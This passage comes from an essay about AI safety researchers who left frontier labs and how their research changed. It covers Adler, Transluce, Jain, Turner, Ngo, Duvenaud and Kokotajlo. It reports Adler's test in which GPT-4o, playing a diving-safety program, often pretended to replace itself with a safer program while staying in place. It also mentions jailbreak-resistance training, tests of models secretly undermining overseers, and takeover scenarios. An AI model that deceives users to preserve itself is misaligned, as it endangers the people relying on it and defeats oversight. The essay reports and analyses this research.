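He guesses that ARC has about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and that its work over the next few years will cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. He is pursuing this approach despite the low odds because few others are trying it, and he thinks most alignment research should be devoted to building scientific understanding of AI systems.

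Hilton himself raises the best objection, which is that existing methods may well be good enough in principle and still fail because developers apply them badly. In that case, his time would be better spent improving how developers use them.

His reasons do not include a lack of compute. ARC does want more compute, and is hiring someone whose duties include securing it and access to models. But that person's main job will be to automate ARC's own research with AI.

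### Why Hilton changed

ARC was already doing theory when Hilton joined, so choosing ARC also meant choosing theory. Saying that he does theory because ARC does is therefore true but explains little. He also had some choice within ARC, which had a project evaluating models that later became METR, but he joined the theorists. Later he ran ARC, so he was no longer simply following an employer's agenda.

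Hilton's background makes his move to theory less surprising. He has a doctorate in set theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and he was posting about the theory of algorithmic probability in 2017. The theory team's advertisement compared the team's work to pure mathematics and theoretical computer science. These facts support a loose version of the selection explanation, that Hilton was a mathematician who returned to mathematics. The stricter version, that he had changed his research agenda before he left, has less support because his published research at OpenAI was still mostly experimental.

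The resource explanation fits the timing, since Hilton's work changed when he moved. But he seems to have left by choice, and he could have kept OpenAI's compute by staying. He also didn't return to his earlier kind of experiment as open-weight models improved and such work became cheap. Habit could explain some of this, because someone who has spent three years on a theory may not want to drop it just because computing gets cheaper. Still, he was not cut off from experiments. His publication list on dblp, a computer science database, includes a 2025 study, written with Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others, of how language models pass on traits through hidden signals in training data. It is a single paper, so it doesn't amount to another change of agenda.

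Beliefs probably mattered too, though Hilton's have to be inferred from his work. His experiments at OpenAI had shown in detail how a training signal fails under optimization pressure, and ARC was looking for methods that would avoid this failure. Christiano's case is stronger evidence that beliefs mattered, because he has stated his and acted on them twice. The second time, he had been evaluating frontier models for the government and could surely have found a senior job at a lab.

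John Schulman, Hilton's co-author on the overoptimization study, chose companies where he could keep training models. Hilton could probably have found a similar job if he had wanted one.

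## Researchers who kept running experiments outside the labs

Jacob Hilton could have kept running experiments after he left OpenAI, but mostly chose not to. Other researchers who left OpenAI and Google DeepMind did keep running them. If the resource explanation held in general, these researchers would be rare, and their experiments would be quite different from their earlier ones.

### Steven Adler's tests of ChatGPT

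Steven Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years, around the time the company closed its AGI Readiness team. He had led safety research and programmes for product launches and more speculative long-term systems, according to the LinkedIn profile that Nolan cites. He now works independently and writes the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*.

In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The day before the withdrawal, Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy. On 8 May he published his first test, which checked whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. He called the results "extremely weird" and concluded that developers were a long way from making AI behave.

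In June he tested whether GPT-4o would protect itself at a user's expense. TechCrunch described the design in *ChatGPT will avoid being shut down in some life-threatening scenarios*:

1. Adler told GPT-4o to play ScubaGPT, a program that divers rely on for their safety.
2. He said he wanted to replace ScubaGPT with a program that made better safety decisions in life-threatening situations.
3. He gave GPT-4o two options. It could replace itself with the safer program, or it could make the user think it had done so while staying in place.

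He repeated this with other roles, including helping people with diabetes, running an autopilot and planning how to keep soldiers safe, according to Audacy's *ChatGPT could self preserve even at the risk of it's user*. TechCrunch reported that GPT-4o chose to stay in place up to 72 percent of the time, but only 18 percent of the time in some scenarios.

The 72 percent figure is easy to overinterpret because GPT-4o was playing a fictional program and had only two options. The test measured what it wrote in a story, and the rate varied from 18 to 72 percent depending on how the story went. The test is better evidence that GPT-4o's concern for users was unreliable than that it had a consistent wish to survive.

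OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did not behave this way, according to AllMind. One possible reason is deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches a model to reason about the company's safety rules before it answers. iAfrica pointed out that GPT-4o lacked this training. Someone at OpenAI could test this explanation by comparing versions of one model trained with and without the method, but Adler could only compare two finished models that differed in many other ways.

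The test itself needed nothing beyond the ability to send prompts, so it would have cost very little.

But Adler has produced much more commentary than experimental work. Of the 12 posts he published in *Clear-Eyed AI* between April and mid-August 2025, two report tests of models. In a third, he checks a popular claim about the number of state AI bills and finds that 40 percent of them barely mention AI. Another describes an afternoon he spent playing a rogue AI in a crisis simulation, and another collects his podcast appearances. The other seven are mostly arguments about policy and risk. That September, he discussed the testing of AI systems and what regulators should do about it on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast for a legal audience (Frazier and Adler, 2025).

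Two of the policy posts suggest that Adler's loss of access may have shaped this mix. In one, he proposes a minimum testing period before a company releases a frontier model. In the other, he asks companies to monitor how they use their own models internally. Both concern work done inside a lab before the public sees a model. Adler could do such work directly when he was a safety lead for product launches, but now he can only urge others to do it.

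That can't be the whole reason, since he could afford far more tests of released models than he has published. When he announced his departure, he already hoped that labs would be candid about the regulation needed to stop a race between them. His beliefs about that race probably explain most of the commentary. His research question is still close to his old one, but his method has partly changed, and his audience is now the general public instead of people inside OpenAI.

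### Transluce and its tools for looking inside models

In his tests, Adler examines only what a model writes. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, also studies what happens inside models. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, once worked at OpenAI, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025). But he is a professor at Berkeley, so he hasn't recently left a lab in the way Adler has.

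Neil Chowdhury, a member of Transluce's founding team, previously worked on safety at OpenAI (MATS's *Neil Chowdhury*). Daniel Johnson announced in December 2024 that he had left Google DeepMind for Transluce, where he wanted to build open technology for "understanding and anticipating new AI behaviors". Chowdhury's profile has too little detail about his OpenAI work to compare it with his work at Transluce, but Johnson's earlier research is well documented.

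While at DeepMind, Johnson released two free tools, Penzai and Treescope, which let researchers inspect, modify and display the parts of a trained model. He writes on his homepage that he hoped they would make it easier for people to start studying neural networks and steering them towards safe behaviour.

His doctoral research at the University of Toronto had the related aim of getting models to report their uncertainty accurately. Johnson's method uses a model trained to predict pairs of answers that two experts would give independently. If the question is digit 2,166 of pi, the model first gives an answer, then is shown one expert's reply, say 7, and predicts the other's. If the model has learned the digit, the reply should not change its prediction. If it hasn't, it might first give each of the ten digits a 10 percent chance, then move almost all of the probability to 7 after seeing the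 reply. The size of the change measures the model's lack of knowledge.

The pairs are needed to separate ignorance from real chance. If the question were how a fair die will land, a model that predicts dice well would not change its prediction of one expert's roll after seeing the other's, because the rolls are independent. Johnson and his co-authors proved that a model that is good at this kind of "cheating" also has well-calibrated estimates of its own ignorance.

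At Transluce, Johnson's colleagues have gone further in checking models' accounts of themselves. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, they train assistant models called Predictive Concept Decoders to read another model's internal states. An assistant translates those states into a short, readable list of concepts and uses the list to answer questions about the model's behaviour, so a person can see which concepts an answer is based on.

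Transluce reports that these assistants become more accurate and easier to interpret with more training. They can also reveal things a model hides or fails to mention, such as a secret hint it used or a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. One published jailbreak example comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model with eight billion parameters that fits on a single chip.

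*Introducing Transluce*, the founders' opening letter, describes a plan to let users search for cases where features related to deception are active inside a model but absent from its output. A model able to deceive its supervisors well would probably be much larger than Llama 8B, so the decoders would be less useful for this search if they worked only on models of that size. Transluce can try the search on large open-weight models, but it would need the developer's help to run it on a closed model.

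Johnson also co-wrote a February 2025 paper on "investigator agents", AI systems that search for prompts that elicit a particular behaviour from a language model (*Daniel D. Johnson*). His case counts against the resource explanation because he kept both his question and his method after the move. However, the work he is known for at DeepMind was building software for existing models. He didn't depend on a lab's largest training runs, so he had less to lose by leaving than someone like John Schulman.

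### Rishub Jain, who had more support outside

Rishub Jain had too little support for his research at Google DeepMind and found more after he left, the opposite of what the resource explanation predicts. He had worked on AlphaFold, the protein-folding project that won a Nobel Prize, before joining the company's AI safety team in 2023. He soon began studying how people and AI could work together to oversee other AI systems.

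In 2024 Jain and his colleagues found that a combination of human and AI oversight identified vulnerabilities better than AI alone, but only by a modest margin. An invented example shows how a combination can win even if the people are worse judges than the AI. Say an AI judge is confident in 80 percent of cases and right in 95 percent of those. In the other 20 percent it is unsure, and right only 60 percent of the time:

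AI alone: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88

Now the AI passes the unsure cases to people, who get 75 percent of them right:

AI with people: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91

The combination gains three points. If a better AI judge were unsure in only 5 percent of cases and accuracies stayed the same, the gain would fall below one point. This helps explain why a modest result discouraged some members of the team. If AI judges keep improving, the benefit of adding people could shrink until it no longer justifies their wages.

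Jain thought he had explored only a small part of the subject. His colleagues disagreed, and he left the team. He stayed at DeepMind but continued the research in his own time and paid for some of the computing power himself.

He kept both the question and the method, although the resource explanation would lead us to expect him to drop the project at this point, or at least to change it to need fewer resources. He did have an advantage over a researcher training large models, because studies of human judgement mostly need people's time and can be done with relatively little compute.

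Jain left DeepMind in May 2026 and founded a nonprofit, Sampura Research, which his former Google colleague Joshua Jacob planned to join. Jain had first asked the funder Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover research expenses, but its staff encouraged him to submit a more ambitious proposal. A news report put the nonprofit's funding at $6.5 million raised and $4.2 million pledged, while the founders' announcement, *Sampura Research*, lists $7 million for the first year and $4 million pledged. These are probably the same sums, rounded.

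Google spends vastly more than that on AI, but Jain says he will have more resources for his own work in the nonprofit world. As a founder who is hiring staff, he has a reason to be upbeat, but his account fits the fact that he bought his own compute while at DeepMind, which people don't usually do when their employer offers them plenty. Resources were probably not his only reason for leaving, since he had also joined a union drive at DeepMind and colleagues who were warning about military uses of AI.

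In its first six months, Sampura plans to build better "judges", which may be people, AI systems or a mixture, and to rank them on a public leaderboard. The founders accept that people will play a smaller role as AI improves, but they argue that human strengths will complement AI's for many years, and that trusted people add a layer of defence that doesn't fail in the same cases as an AI. This is a reasonable answer to the shrinking gain in the example above. An average over ordinary cases is a poor guide to cases where an AI judge is confidently wrong, perhaps because it shares a blind spot with the model it is judging.

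Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, doubts the value of another general benchmark and wants researchers to develop tests for the particular ways people use AI. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that reasonable people disagree about issues like cultural bias and dependence on AI companions, so whoever runs a leaderboard would have to decide whose verdict counts as correct. The commenter also noted that better judges would help companies train more capable models, which is in tension with Sampura's aim of helping safety more than capabilities.

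Resources may have influenced where Jain worked without changing what he worked on. Only the compute his employer would let him use for this project mattered to him, and that was much less than DeepMind owned.

### Alex Turner, after Gemini

Alex Turner had far more model access to lose than Jain did. According to NDTV's *Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company*, he resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026 because Google had agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon without binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

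Some of Turner's last experiments at the lab would have been very hard to run anywhere else. In posts from November 2025, he compared ways of making Gemini 2.5 Flash treat a manipulative prompt as it would treat the plain version of the same request. Training the model to give the same words in both cases reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 67.8 percent to 2.9 percent, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Training its activations to match instead stopped fewer jailbreaks but caused hardly any extra refusals.

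He also found that the two methods changed the model differently, with training on words pushing the activations for the two prompts further apart. An outsider could imitate training on words through a fine-tuning service, but only someone with access to Gemini's internals could have tried the other method on it or discovered that difference.

Turner has already worked without that kind of access. Before he joined DeepMind, he helped introduce steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its activations as it runs. MATS's *Alex Turner* lists projects that used GPT-2-XL and Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download. Earlier still, he proved theorems about why AI systems might seek power, so he could also return to theory.

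Turner has not announced a research plan. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), published in July, he wrote that he was unemployed and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. He had thought in February that he might do better safety work elsewhere, but did not say what that work would be. JawaPos' *AI Google untuk Pentagon Picu Gejolak Internal* (2026), an Indonesian report that draws on Business Insider, said, also in July, that he was doing independent safety work while he decided what to do next.

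He campaigned inside Google for months and, on his holidays, wrote a 25-page framework for military AI contracts, with rules for human control and a review body. He has since published a general version. This is weak evidence of a lasting turn to policy, because it is a single document and he wrote it to stop one deal.

Turner left for ethical reasons and apparently accepted that he would lose access to frontier models. OpenAI's safety team had approached him, but he chose not to pursue a job there, so if he does stop experimenting on frontier models, a shortage of resources alone will not explain it.

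### What they gave up

None of these researchers seems to have published a list of the experiments they had to abandon, but their old jobs and current access give a fair idea of what might be on it.

| Researcher | Work at the lab | Work since | Access used since | Probably out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | Safety research and programmes for product launches | Prompting tests, with much more commentary | Paid or public access to released models | Testing models before release, or comparing versions from training |
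| Johnson | Tools for inspecting trained models | Tools for understanding AI systems | Open weights, at least for some of Transluce's work | Reading the activations of closed frontier models |
| Jain | Combined human and AI oversight | The same, on a larger scale | Not yet clear | Using his judges in a frontier model's training without a lab's agreement |
| Turner | Training experiments on Gemini | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Training Gemini's activations |

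Little evidence suggests that Adler, Johnson or Jain chose new questions to suit the models they could access. Adler wanted to know how ChatGPT treats its users, and GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. Johnson was already making tools for inspecting models before he left DeepMind, and Jain's project began more than two years before his nonprofit did.

These researchers seem to answer the parts of their questions that they can study from outside the labs, a narrowing that their choice of topics alone doesn't reveal. Adler can show that a released model behaves badly, but he has to leave the cause to people who can see how OpenAI trained it. Transluce can demonstrate a decoder on Llama 8B, but no one yet knows how well it would work on the newest Claude.

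These cases count most clearly against the idea that researchers need a frontier lab to run any experiments. They are weaker evidence about people whose work required very large training runs, because none of the three who have kept running experiments is known for that kind of work. All three also left late enough to have much better open-weight models than Hilton had in 2023.

If Sampura's first judges work, its founders want to use them to train, evaluate and monitor frontier models, which would require a lab's agreement. They may test the judges with independent evaluators first.

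## Richard Ngo and David Duvenaud: towards theories of agency and society

After leaving the labs, Richard Ngo and David Duvenaud turned mostly to conceptual questions, though both know how to train models and could have made experiments their main work, as Johnson and Jain did. Ngo is trying to work out what an agent is, while Duvenaud asks what would happen to people in a society that no longer needed their work. Both gave intellectual reasons for the change, so the belief explanation should fit them well if those were their real reasons.

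### Ngo's move from engineering to philosophy

Ngo studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford, took a master's in machine learning at Cambridge, and worked at DeepMind as a research engineer until about 2020. There he worked with Jan Leike on early versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most of their experiments involved simulated robots that hopped or found their way through mazes, he told Stephen Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast *Manifold*.

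Ngo decided to leave DeepMind before he had an offer from OpenAI, and spent a year at Cambridge on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning, which he didn't finish. He wanted to know what people meant by AGI and what the arguments about existential risk were based on. He had been asking these questions since he joined DeepMind, where he found everyone more confused about them than he had expected.

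Sam Altman, who wanted an in-house futurist, then contacted Ngo on Facebook. Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021, met Altman regularly and felt few of the usual pressures to do particular kinds of research. Filan (2022) introduced him in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* as a researcher on AI governance and forecasting.

When Ngo resigned in November 2024, he had not done experimental work for about four years. He had spent most of that time at OpenAI, which had plenty of compute and some of the world's most advanced models, so losing access can't explain why he stopped running experiments.

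Ngo may have left DeepMind for career reasons as well as intellectual ones. He was a research engineer without a doctorate, and he wanted to do philosophy. He told Hsu that the company cared a lot about academic credentials at the time and wanted people to have PhDs, so he would have struggled to create an unusual role for himself there.

### Independence and agent foundations

Ngo wrote in his resignation message, quoted in Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, that "unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months" made it harder for him to trust that his work at the company would benefit the world. He said he had other reasons too, and that he planned to do "mostly-independent" research on governance and alignment. His boss, Miles Brundage, had left the month before, when OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team, so Ngo's job had probably become less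 attractive.

His research question did change after he left. He now places himself in agent foundations. He considers this and interpretability the two most central kinds of alignment research, because both try to understand intelligence itself. He came to this gradually, telling Hsu that he spent several years looking for flaws in the worldview of Paul Christiano, who had done the most to connect alignment with ordinary machine learning. In 2026 he wrote that his research was moving towards more foundational questions than he had expected.

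Meanwhile he had lost faith in some of the labs' experimental work. He thinks much of their scalable oversight research has no clear principles behind it. He also finds it hard to see how OpenAI's weak-to-strong research could have led to much progress, even if it had achieved its aims.

Ngo's intended audience also changed. He used to write papers hoping to spread ideas to someone more competent who would solve the problem. He now thinks many people in the field share this hope and that it holds them back, so he tries to work on the problem directly and to interest the few people who might become curious about it.

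He believes institutions limit what researchers think about, even if only subtly. He thinks academic papers are a poor place to develop a vague concept because authors have to present a clean formalism, even if it is the wrong one. Many researchers know more mathematics or economics than he does, so he hopes his advantage will be enough freedom to "think the unpublishable thoughts" until they lead to publishable ones. Even so, he was willing to give up some of this independence in 2026, when he accepted a post in agent foundations at Resolution, the nonprofit Irving co-founded. Resolution withdrew the offer because of his public political statements.

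### The trouble with a single utility function

The standard model of a rational agent has beliefs, which are probabilities, and a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility = sum of (probability of each outcome × utility of that outcome)

Ngo thinks this works well for one-off choices between fixed options but badly for agents that learn. It treats beliefs and goals as separate, although an agent uses the same concepts for both. For example, someone who wants to be kind to animals may want different things after learning that shrimp can feel pain. Agents also learn many habits by trial and error before they know why the habits work.

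Ngo is most concerned with internal conflict. He thinks of an intelligent agent as a group of subagents, each with its own beliefs and goals, and uses this to explain why he sometimes procrastinates instead of going to bed. He sees similar conflicts inside companies and countries, so he wants a "scale-free" theory, one that applies equally well to parts of a mind, whole people and large groups. He calls his proposal coalitional agency.

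Ngo's own example has two agents who share some cake, but it works just as well with two subagents in one person. Say the person has ten free hours at the weekend. One subagent wants to write and the other wants to run, and each gets one point of utility for every hour it is given. Harsanyi's theorem, a result about combining utilities, says that under reasonable-seeming conditions, a pair that acts as a single utility maximiser must maximise a weighted average of the two utilities:

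combined utility = w × hours of writing + (1 − w) × hours of running

If w is 0.6, ten hours of writing score 6, an even split scores 5 and ten hours of running score 4, so the writer gets the whole weekend. If w is 0.4, the runner does. If w is exactly 0.5, every division scores 5, so the person has no preference between them, and a tiny bribe could shift all ten hours to either activity. No value of w makes an even split better than every other division.

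The subagents could toss a coin for the weekend, but a utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes. The loser would also have a strong reason to break the agreement.

Ngo suggests that the subagents should agree on a way of making decisions, ideally one that is in each subagent's best interest to follow. For example, the writer could divide the hours into two shares and let the runner choose one. If the writer divides them into seven and three, the runner will take the seven, so the writer does best by dividing them evenly. Neither has to trust the other, and they can use the same method again next weekend.

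### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo proposes a different method for each kind of decision a mind has to make. For predictions, the subagents could trade in a market. Suppose the writer thinks the chance of rain is 80 percent and the runner thinks it is 30 percent. The runner sells the writer a share that pays one point if it rains, at a price of 0.5 points. The writer expects to gain 0.3 points, and the runner expects to gain 0.2. Over many trades, the better forecaster gets richer and so has more influence on the price.

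He suggests choosing actions by auction, because a complicated plan usually needs one subagent in charge of all its parts. The subagents bid for control, and the winner keeps whatever reward its plan brings. If the writer expects its plan to be worth 6 points, it won't bid 7, because it would expect to lose a point. This discourages subagents from exaggerating how good their plans are.

Neither method can settle a disagreement about values, because no later event will prove one side right. For these disagreements, Ngo suggests voting by random ballot, which picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Suppose the writer has 60 percent of the votes and the runner has 40 percent. If each votes for a weekend entirely its own way, the writer can expect 6 points and the runner 4. If some hours suit writing and others suit running, so that a mixed weekend is worth 7 points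 to each, both gain by voting for that instead. But, as Ngo points out, each subagent can also gain by starting with an extreme demand and trading it for concessions.

The whole agent's beliefs would then be the prices in its market, and its goals would be the results of its votes. Ngo also arrives at this picture from active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats a goal as a belief held so firmly that the agent acts to make it true. He likes that the theory unites beliefs and goals, but as far as he knows it doesn't explain how goals inside one agent might compete strategically. His main conjecture is that utility maximisers who bargained ideally over how to make decisions would often end up with something like his markets, auctions and votes. He has called the work vague and tentative, and has asked people with strong mathematical skills for help.

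One commenter objected that Ngo's example makes utility maximisers look worse than they are. Suppose an hour of writing is worth 1.2 points on wet weekends, an hour of running is worth 1.2 on dry ones, and all other hours are worth 1. If the combined agent gives both subagents equal weight, it spends each weekend entirely on the more valuable activity. If half of all weekends are wet, each subagent can expect 6 points per weekend, compared with 5.5 if they always split the hours evenly, so both should be happy to accept that deal in advance.

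Ngo replied that such a deal breaks down if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Each subagent would gain by lying about how valuable its hours were. On a wet weekend the runner would get nothing, so it would have a reason to back out. Outsiders could also change the result by making one activity a little cheaper. Ngo sees these problems as signs that the standard theory is missing something important.

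Ngo's reply shows that a weighted average is a bad agreement for subagents that can lie or walk away, but not that the subagents themselves need anything more than ordinary utility functions. Economists already use such functions to study bargainers who lie and break promises, so coalitional agency will need to explain something that their theories can't.

Ngo thinks AI models may already provide some examples. Training a model to pursue one set of values can make it easier to bring out the opposite set, which he compares to the way Republicans and Democrats push each other apart. Researchers could test this on open-weight models, much as others have tested emergent misalignment. But Ngo told Hsu that his own research was closer to game theory, and that he hoped to supply concepts that interpretability researchers could look for inside networks.

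According to MATS's page *Richard Ngo*, he is still independent, and the researchers he mentors have recently studied topics such as how a person's past, present and future selves might have partly conflicting interests. He could afford to run small experiments, so he seems to have made theory his main work by choice.

The selection explanation fits Ngo's method best, since he had stopped experimenting years before he left OpenAI. His interest in philosophy also predates all his jobs, as he had moved between philosophy and machine learning since he was a student. The belief explanation better fits his turn from governance to agent foundations, although independence made that turn easier. He has also implied that he is wealthier than many younger researchers, so he may have been able to afford to act on his beliefs when others could not.

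### Duvenaud's sabbatical at Anthropic

Ngo complained to Hsu that tenured professors are free to study anything but somehow carry on with whatever they studied before. David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto since 2016, is an exception. He was best known for his work on new kinds of neural networks, but around 2017 he and his colleague Roger Grosse decided to try to contribute to AI safety.

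In 2023 and 2024, Duvenaud spent a sabbatical of about a year and a half at Anthropic, where he led the Alignment Evaluations team (MATS's *David Duvenaud*). The team tested whether AI models could secretly undermine the people overseeing them. He returned to his job in Toronto at the end of the sabbatical, so his departure, unlike most of those covered so far, needs no explanation.

Filan (2025) interviewed Duvenaud in the week his sabbatical at Anthropic ended. Duvenaud said that he now had tenure and some reputation, so he wanted to work on problems that nobody else had an incentive to tackle. He said that Anthropic's alignment science had been much smaller when he arrived, but many people with good judgement and technical skills were now doing it. Hardly anyone, in his view, was asking what should happen after they succeeded. He had been asking safety researchers that question since before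 his sabbatical.

In January 2025 he, Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and others published *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which gives a pessimistic answer.

### How people could lose control without a takeover

Most stories about an AI catastrophe involve machines that suddenly seize power. Duvenaud and his co-authors argue that people could lose control of their future slowly, through ordinary economic and political competition. As he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, this could happen even if every AI system faithfully did what its operators wanted. The argument goes roughly like this:

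1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
2. AI will eventually do almost everything that people do for these institutions, and do it better or more cheaply.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to replace people, even if those in charge would rather keep them.
4. Institutions that don't need people will have less reason to treat them well, and people will have less power to make them.
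5. People will struggle to coordinate against this, and it will become harder as they lose influence.

If all of this is right, people could permanently lose control even though nobody wanted them to.

As evidence for the first step, Duvenaud cites Allan Dafoe's account of why Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s. Armies with muskets were beating knights and poorly armed peasants, and such armies needed soldiers with some education. The elites resisted, but competition forced them to invest in their subjects. Duvenaud thinks that once states no longer need educated citizens, competition could push them to invest less in them.

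Many economists would reject the second step, because people can usually find something useful to do at some wage. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks that employing people may be more trouble than it is worth. He compares them to 12-year-olds, whom most companies wouldn't hire even for a dollar an hour. Competition would also push employers to replace people they would rather keep. If AI surgeons become much safer than human ones, for example, a hospital that lets a person operate will seem reckless. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

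The fourth step is harder to defend. Workers can strike today, and soldiers can refuse to support a coup, but neither threat means much to a government with robot workers and soldiers. Duvenaud gives the example of Saudi Arabia, which gets most of its wealth from oil and gives its citizens little political freedom. But he also mentions Norway, which was already a strong democracy when it became rich from oil and has shared the money widely. Norway suggests that good institutions can last for decades after a government finds another source of income, if people build them early enough. It is an imperfect counterexample, though, because Norway still needs its citizens in many other ways.

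Duvenaud cites the leaders of the AI companies as evidence that coordination is difficult. Several of them believed that AI could threaten human survival, and each responded by starting or joining a competing company.

### Would people still own the machines?

*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will lose economic power along with their wages. The main objection, made in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, is that some people will still own capital, which will earn them a large income that superhuman AI can invest for them.

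A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose people own 90 percent of all capital at first, and organisations or AI systems outside their control own the rest. Capital earns 20 percent a year. People spend half of their returns, so their wealth grows by 10 percent a year, while the others reinvest everything. After 50 years:

people's wealth = 90 × 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 10,600

other wealth = 10 × 1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 91,000

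People are now about 117 times richer than at the start, but they own only a tenth of everything. If the price of land has risen as fast as total wealth, they can afford only about a ninth as much land as before. Duvenaud expects something like this. In his scenario, people live in luxury for a long time and get into trouble only when land or energy becomes scarce and they have to compete with the machine economy for it.

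But the result depends on the 10 percent that people didn't control. If people start out owning all the capital and nothing else can ever own any, their share stays at 100 percent however much they spend. The argument therefore works only if wealth can pass out of human control. Duvenaud thinks AI systems may eventually gain legal rights, or the law may stop protecting owners who contribute nothing and no longer understand what they own. He compares such owners to the English monarchs, who once had absolute power and gradually became figureheads. He admitted to Wiblin that this was one of the vaguer parts of his story and that people might keep a small income forever.

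As a real example, he also said that ordinary people couldn't buy shares in Anthropic or xAI in August 2025, so they were missing one of the largest increases in wealth in history.

Wiblin asked why people's AI advisers wouldn't warn them in time. Duvenaud called this the biggest reason for hope, but he pointed out that people can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it, and that governments may not let citizens have AI that is good at organising protests. His reply is reasonable. If he is right, the outcome depends on whether coordination improves faster than people lose influence, and nobody can yet estimate how fast either will happen.

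Duvenaud told Wiblin there was a 70 to 80 percent chance that almost everything he values would be gone by 2100, through either a sudden takeover or a gradual loss of control. If he counted a future full of flourishing non-human successors as good, he would put the chance of disaster at only 5 or 10 percent. Most of his pessimism therefore comes from his judgement about which futures are good, and someone could accept all his predictions but disagree with that judgement.

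### What Duvenaud has done since

According to MATS, Duvenaud now works mainly on what he calls "civilizational alignment", or how to keep states and institutions serving people after AGI. He also co-directs the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (LawZero's *David Duvenaud*). His audience has grown to include economists, historians and political scientists. He told Wiblin he hoped his amateur attempts at their subjects would provoke them into doing better.

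In 2025 Duvenaud helped organise a workshop on whether there is any good and stable way to arrange society after AGI. Ngo argued in a talk there that people had formed their moral instincts in a world of rough equals, and would have to adapt them to relationships more like those between parents and children. Another speaker argued that competition between states limits how much they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Someone then applied to the workshop with a mathematical model in which two rival powers keep spending heavily on welfare. Duvenaud was delighted that someone had finally made a claim clear enough for another person to rebut.

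He also still trains models. With Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, he has been training language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1930. The researchers can then measure how much probability such a model assigns to real headlines from 1940, and adjust their method until its predictions improve. They hope to use the same method with a model trained on text up to 2025 to forecast the 2030s. The hardest part has been keeping later knowledge out of the old text, since a single document with the wrong date can give the model information about later events.

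This experiment is technical, but it is meant to help answer Duvenaud's new question. He wants better forecasts of what would happen under particular policies, so that governments can see a danger early enough to agree on a response.

### How far to trust their reasons

Duvenaud says he switched to gradual disempowerment because he thought one more researcher would make a bigger difference there. His reason is unusual because he never decided that his old work was unimportant. He has written that the risk of AI turning on people is still underfunded in absolute terms, and that gradual disempowerment is "much less shovel-ready" as a subject.

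That reason is partly about resources, although Duvenaud doesn't present it that way. Anthropic could test its unreleased models with a large team, and a professor in Toronto could add much less to that work. A problem that labs are well equipped to study tends to seem less neglected to someone outside them. Losing his access may therefore have influenced his choice, even if he believes the reason he gave.

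Duvenaud was interested in the question before he went to Anthropic, and he could describe much of the argument the week he left. This supports the selection explanation and makes it unlikely that he invented an intellectual reason afterwards to justify losing access. The belief explanation also fits, because he was convinced that technical alignment had become less neglected during his sabbatical. Tenure made the change easier, but it would have protected him equally well if he had continued with evaluations.

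Ngo's reasons are harder to separate from his circumstances, because when he resigned from OpenAI in November 2024, his boss had just left and he no longer trusted the company. This can explain why he left, but not why he chose to study subagents rather than AI policy, which he could also have studied outside a lab.

Duvenaud's comments about his historical models suggest that lack of compute isn't why he avoids experiments. In 2025 his team was using small models and wanted help, but he told Wiblin that his greatest fear was spending his time on enjoyable technical problems instead of the ones that matter. With a large computing grant, he would probably build bigger historical models, and perhaps be more tempted by such problems, rather than return to testing frontier models.

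## Daniel Kokotajlo: forecasting before, during and after OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo changed his research question less than Ngo or Duvenaud did. He wrote a detailed forecast of AI's future a year before he joined OpenAI, worked on scenario planning there, and has run a forecasting nonprofit since he left. He never depended on OpenAI's computing cluster, but he lost his inside view of a frontier lab when he left.

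### The 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had been thinking about AI for about a decade, and that GPT-3 convinced him in 2020 that it would probably transform the world in his lifetime. In August 2021, while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, he published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued this way up to 2026. This method made him ask at every step what would really happen next, whereas most authors choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it. He planned to continue until the story reached a singularity, extinction or utopia.

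ChatGPT was still more than a year away. In the scenario, companies turn their models into entertaining but unreliable chatbots in 2022, the hype peaks in 2023, and useful AI assistants arrive in 2026. By 2025, developers care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before they answer. The models also write notes to themselves as they work. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo told Collier (2026) that these notes were basically chain of thought, the written reasoning that many of today's models produce before they answer.

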